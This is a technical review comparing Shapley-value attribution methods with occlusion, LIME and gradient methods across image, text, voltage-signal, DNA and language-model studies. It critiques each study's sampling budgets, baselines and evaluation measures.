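SmoothGrad has almost the same correlation as ViT Shapley for the true class, but it is close to random on the deletion test. The pooling probably explains this difference. Removing more patches usually lowers the probability of the true class and, if the scores are positive, increases the sum of the removed scores. A map that gave every patch the same positive score would therefore get a high correlation without identifying which patches matter.

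The negative figures fit this explanation. A blank image contains no evidence for any of the ten classes, so the probability of a wrong class tends to rise from near zero towards 0.1 as patches are removed. The same all-positive map then has a negative correlation of about the same size. ViT Shapley's lead of 0.006 over layer-wise relevance propagation is well within the reported uncertainty of 0.015, so it is very weak evidence of a real difference, but the result for other classes is informative. ViT Shapley produces a separate map for each class, whereas the other methods' maps were often similar across classes.

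Testing one coalition size at a time removes the effect of pooling. In these tests, occlusion did best when nearly all the patches were present, as expected from its definition, and ViT Shapley did best overall.

#### Other evaluators

The main tests favour ViT Shapley in one respect, because the fine-tuned classifier they use on masked images also supplied the value function for training the explainer. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated the deletion test on ImageNette with a separate evaluator, trained from the start on partial images. Deleting the patches that ViT Shapley ranked highest still reduced accuracy fastest. Several baselines beat it only under ROAR, where the shape of the removed region may have revealed the correct class.

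The results held for the pet photographs, for smaller and larger transformers, and for a classifier trained with random masking. The explainer's scores correlated at about 0.8 with converged Shapley values, so these tests show that good approximations can beat occlusion by a wide margin, but not how exact values would rank.

### Retinal scans and text classifiers

Guo and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP with occlusion on more kinds of network while testing their own trained explainer, DeepFaith. They ranked 15 methods for images and nine for text on ten measures, then averaged each method's ranks, so a lower average is better. DeiT is a vision transformer, while EfficientNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional.

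| Data | Network | Kernel SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | DeiT | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Retinal scans | EfficientNet | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Retinal scans | ResNet-50 | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet photographs | EfficientNet | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| IMDB reviews | LSTM | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| IMDB reviews | transformer | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| AG News | LSTM | 6.4 | 2.9 |
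| AG News | transformer | 3.9 | 2.7 |

(The table omits DeiT on ImageNet because the appendix prints the EfficientNet results for retinal scans in its place.)

Architecture alone doesn't explain when Kernel SHAP scores better than occlusion. On the retinal scans, Kernel SHAP is ahead for the transformer and behind for both convolutional networks, but on ImageNet it is ahead for the same two convolutional architectures. It is behind on all four text tasks, two of which use transformers.

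The small sampling budget makes any such explanation doubtful. Guo and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP only ten samples per input, with images of 196 patches and texts of up to 500 tokens. A regression on ten outputs can't determine 196 scores, so most of the result depends on chance and on how the software sets the scores that the data don't determine. Yet on DeiT, Kernel SHAP had the best deletion score of all 15 methods, at 0.314 compared with 0.479 for occlusion. That such a poor estimate scored best is another sign that deletion is a weak measure of closeness to the Shapley values.

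The average ranks also count some results more than once. On the retinal scans, the deletion score and a second measure, region perturbation, add up to almost 1 for every method. Region perturbation is the average fall in output as regions disappear, so it repeats the deletion score with the sign reversed. A third measure, iterative removal of features, is also nearly the same. The ranking of methods can also change between measures. For EfficientNet on retinal scans, Kernel SHAP is better than occlusion at deletion (0.303 against 0.360) but much worse at insertion (0.403 against 0.845).

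In 2020, Pepa Atanasova, Jakob Grue Simonsen and colleagues tested Shapley sampling, occlusion, LIME and several gradient methods on convolutional, LSTM and transformer text classifiers. They measured several properties, including agreement with words that people had marked as important and the effect of masking the top-scoring words. Gradient methods did best overall. That ranking is useful for choosing one method for several purposes, but agreement with people is a poor way to judge explanations of a network that makes its predictions for the wrong reasons.

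### Voltage signals and DNA

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) compares explanations of a convolutional network that identifies disturbances in mains voltage, such as a brief sag or a burst of oscillation. It uses synthetic signals in which the location of the disturbance is known. Each signal has 640 time steps, covering ten cycles. The comparison includes 300 signals, 20 for each of 15 kinds of disturbance.

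Occlusion slid a one-cycle window across the signal in steps of an eighth of a cycle and set the values inside it to zero, which took 74 runs. LIME and Kernel SHAP each divided the signal into 40 blocks and used 128 samples.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Agreement with single-window effects | Overlap with the true disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.294 | 0.450 | 0.220 | 0.715 |
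| LIME | 0.293 | 0.451 | 0.052 | 0.639 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.025 | 0.621 |

Kernel SHAP is worst at deletion and slightly better than the other two methods at insertion. The third column gives the rank correlation between each window's score and the fall in output when only that window is removed. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi take the low correlations for LIME and Kernel SHAP as a sign that these methods' rankings hardly reflect the network's sensitivity. However, the fall in output after removing one window is the occlusion score, so even exact Shapley values could correlate poorly with it if the network responds to several parts of the signal together.

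The budgets were also unequal. Kernel SHAP had more runs than occlusion, but it had only about three per block and had to estimate an average over many coalitions. Occlusion scores from a fixed network have no sampling error.

Replacing part of a signal with zeros works poorly for interruptions, because the voltage is already almost zero and the replacement changes almost nothing. The overlap between the occlusion map and the true disturbance was only about 0.38 for interruptions, compared with 0.67 for sags. Shapley values with a zero baseline would have the same problem.

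Biologists who study neural networks trained on DNA often use in-silico mutagenesis, a form of occlusion that replaces letters of the sequence one at a time with each of the other three and records the change in output. A sequence of 200 letters takes 600 runs. The mutated sequences stay close to real DNA, whereas Deep SHAP often uses shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines, and shuffling destroys most of the sequence's structure.

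The two methods should therefore disagree when a sequence repeats a useful pattern. If a protein can attach at either of two sites and the network needs only one, occlusion misses both sites, while Shapley values credit them equally. Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje used this kind of saturation to argue for DeepLIFT in 2017. But the disagreement can also come from an error in Deep SHAP, because its layer-by-layer rule is approximate. Mutating both sites together would help to tell the two cases apart. If the output falls sharply, the sites were duplicates that mutagenesis had missed.

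### A language model that reads tables

In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model to classify table rows written out as text. One dataset had 14 fields about a person's work and background, with income as the label, and the other had 13 fields about heart disease. Each field, such as "age:50", is one feature, and the method removes it by deleting the whole field from the prompt. The value of a coalition is the similarity between the model's class probabilities for the shortened prompt and those for the full one.

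The method evaluates up to 800 coalitions and scores each field by the average value of the coalitions that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. Almost all of the coalitions are a uniform random sample, so the scores approach Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values as the sample grows. The method then subtracts the lowest score from all of them and rescales the results to sum to 1, which removes the signs and any connection with the size of the prediction.

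In deletion tests, the probability of the predicted class fell faster with these rankings than with a random order or a ranking from XGBoost, a boosted-tree model trained on the same task. Both are weak baselines. The XGBoost ranking explains a different model, and the two models' overall rankings had a correlation of only about 0.65.

Occlusion would have been a better comparison and would have needed no extra runs, because the 800 coalitions always include every prompt with one field missing. Chaudhary and colleagues could also have computed exact Shapley values for a few rows and measured the error directly, since fourteen fields have only 16,384 coalitions, about 20 times the budget.

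Using similarity as the value function also means that a feature can score high even if it lowers the probability of the predicted class. Suppose including a person's age lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.8. Deleting the age moves the probabilities away from those for the full prompt, so age can receive a high score. But the deletion also raises the probability of the predicted class, which counts against the method in a deletion test.

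### Agreement between methods and effects inside a language model

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on tabular, text and image models. They found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and that practitioners usually resolved these disagreements with rules of thumb. Even when most methods agree, their answer may be wrong, because methods that share a baseline or a value function can share its errors.

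Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured how well SHAP attributions agreed with the effects of interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Their features were patterns from a sparse autoencoder rather than words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which here held 32,768 patterns from the seventh layer.

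The experiment had the following steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on single sentences from film reviews and record the pattern strengths at the last token.
2. Train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from these strengths whether the review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network with 32 hidden units.
3. Explain the probe with SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the change from the baseline, and average the scores over 2,000 sentences.
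4. Increase one pattern at a time inside GPT-2 and measure the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
5. Correlate the scores with these changes over 116 commonly active patterns, once for size (importance) and once with the signs included (direction).

For the neural probe, the three explanation methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Their agreement with the interventions was much weaker:

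| Probe and score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Linear probe, raw weights | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 (not significant) |

Even the importance results are fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with random sets of 20 patterns, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention.

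That conclusion is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than the correlations suggest, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2 itself. A pattern can help the probe classify a review as positive without affecting GPT-2's next-word prediction, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could correlate weakly with the intervention results. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know whether the scores identify patterns that matter to the language model. A test of SHAP as an explanation of the probe would change the patterns and measure the probe's output.

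#### Averages that cancel

The direction results have a further problem. For a linear probe with weight wⱼ on pattern j, the average SHAP score is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\bigl(\bar x_j^{\,\text{eval}}-\bar x_j^{\,\text{base}}\bigr)$$

The first average in brackets is the pattern's mean strength over the 2,000 explained sentences, and the second is its mean over the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference between the means is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. If a weight is 2 and the two means are 0.50 and 0.47, the score is +0.06. If a different 100 baseline sentences had a mean of 0.53, the score would be −0.06.

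The neural probe has the same problem, because swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of a Shapley value. Signed scores therefore cancel when averaged, and the averages give almost no information about direction, however good the individual explanations are. The raw weights don't cancel in this way, which helps explain their correlation of 0.41.

Scores for single sentences avoid the cancellation and are a fairer test of SHAP, but the results are still weak. In 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set one pattern at a time to zero and compared the effect with that sentence's own SHAP scores. Among active patterns, the average correlation for direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. For importance, the averaged scores did better on the neural probe, at 0.37 compared with 0.08 for the single-sentence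 scores.

In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed used edits with a known effect. They added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only sentiment word from another sentence, with 100 pairs of each kind. They then measured how well high scores identified the patterns that the edit had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for deletions.

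They suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many patterns. The baseline may also contribute. About 87 percent of pattern strengths are zero, so the average strength of many patterns is close to zero. Once the word is gone, a pattern it had activated is near its baseline and gets little credit, like a black pixel against a black baseline.

### Removal rules, estimator error and architecture

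Results that seem to conflict become easier to understand once we compare the number of runs behind each set of Shapley-type scores:

| Test | Features | Runs per feature | Compared with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley on photographs and X-rays | 196 patches | as accurate as about 600 for plain Kernel SHAP | far ahead at deletion |
| Kernel SHAP on voltage signals | 40 blocks | about 3 | behind at deletion, slightly ahead at insertion |
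| Kernel SHAP on retinal scans | 196 patches | about 0.05 | ahead on one network, behind on two |
| Kernel SHAP on reviews and news | 128 to 500 tokens | less than 0.1 | behind on all four tasks |

Shapley-type scores won most clearly where they were estimated best, and their losses came in tests with very few runs. Blücher and colleagues' comparison fits this pattern, since Shapley values for only 25 image regions beat occlusion on their main measure. The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways. A direct test would increase Kernel SHAP's budget on the voltage signals or the retinal scans and keep everything else fixed. If estimator error caused the poor results, they should improve steadily as the scores converge.

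The effect of the removal rule is harder to separate from the effect of the estimate. The vision transformers had been trained to handle missing patches, so their outputs stayed sensible even for nearly empty images. The voltage network had no such training, and its Shapley values include many outputs for signals that are mostly zeros. Occlusion blanks only one cycle in ten, so it depends much less on how the network handles strange inputs. More runs would not solve this, because the exact Shapley values would include the same outputs. Fine-tuning the voltage network on partly blanked signals might solve it, but the explanation would then describe the fine-tuned network.

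There is little evidence so far that architecture decides which method does better. Guo and colleagues provide the closest comparison, because they tested several networks on the same images with the same settings. But on EfficientNet, occlusion did better for retinal scans and Kernel SHAP did better for photographs. With ten samples per image, part of that reversal could be noise, and repeating Kernel SHAP with new random samples would show how much. Covert and colleagues found consistent results across four sizes of vision transformer, but all four share the same basic design.
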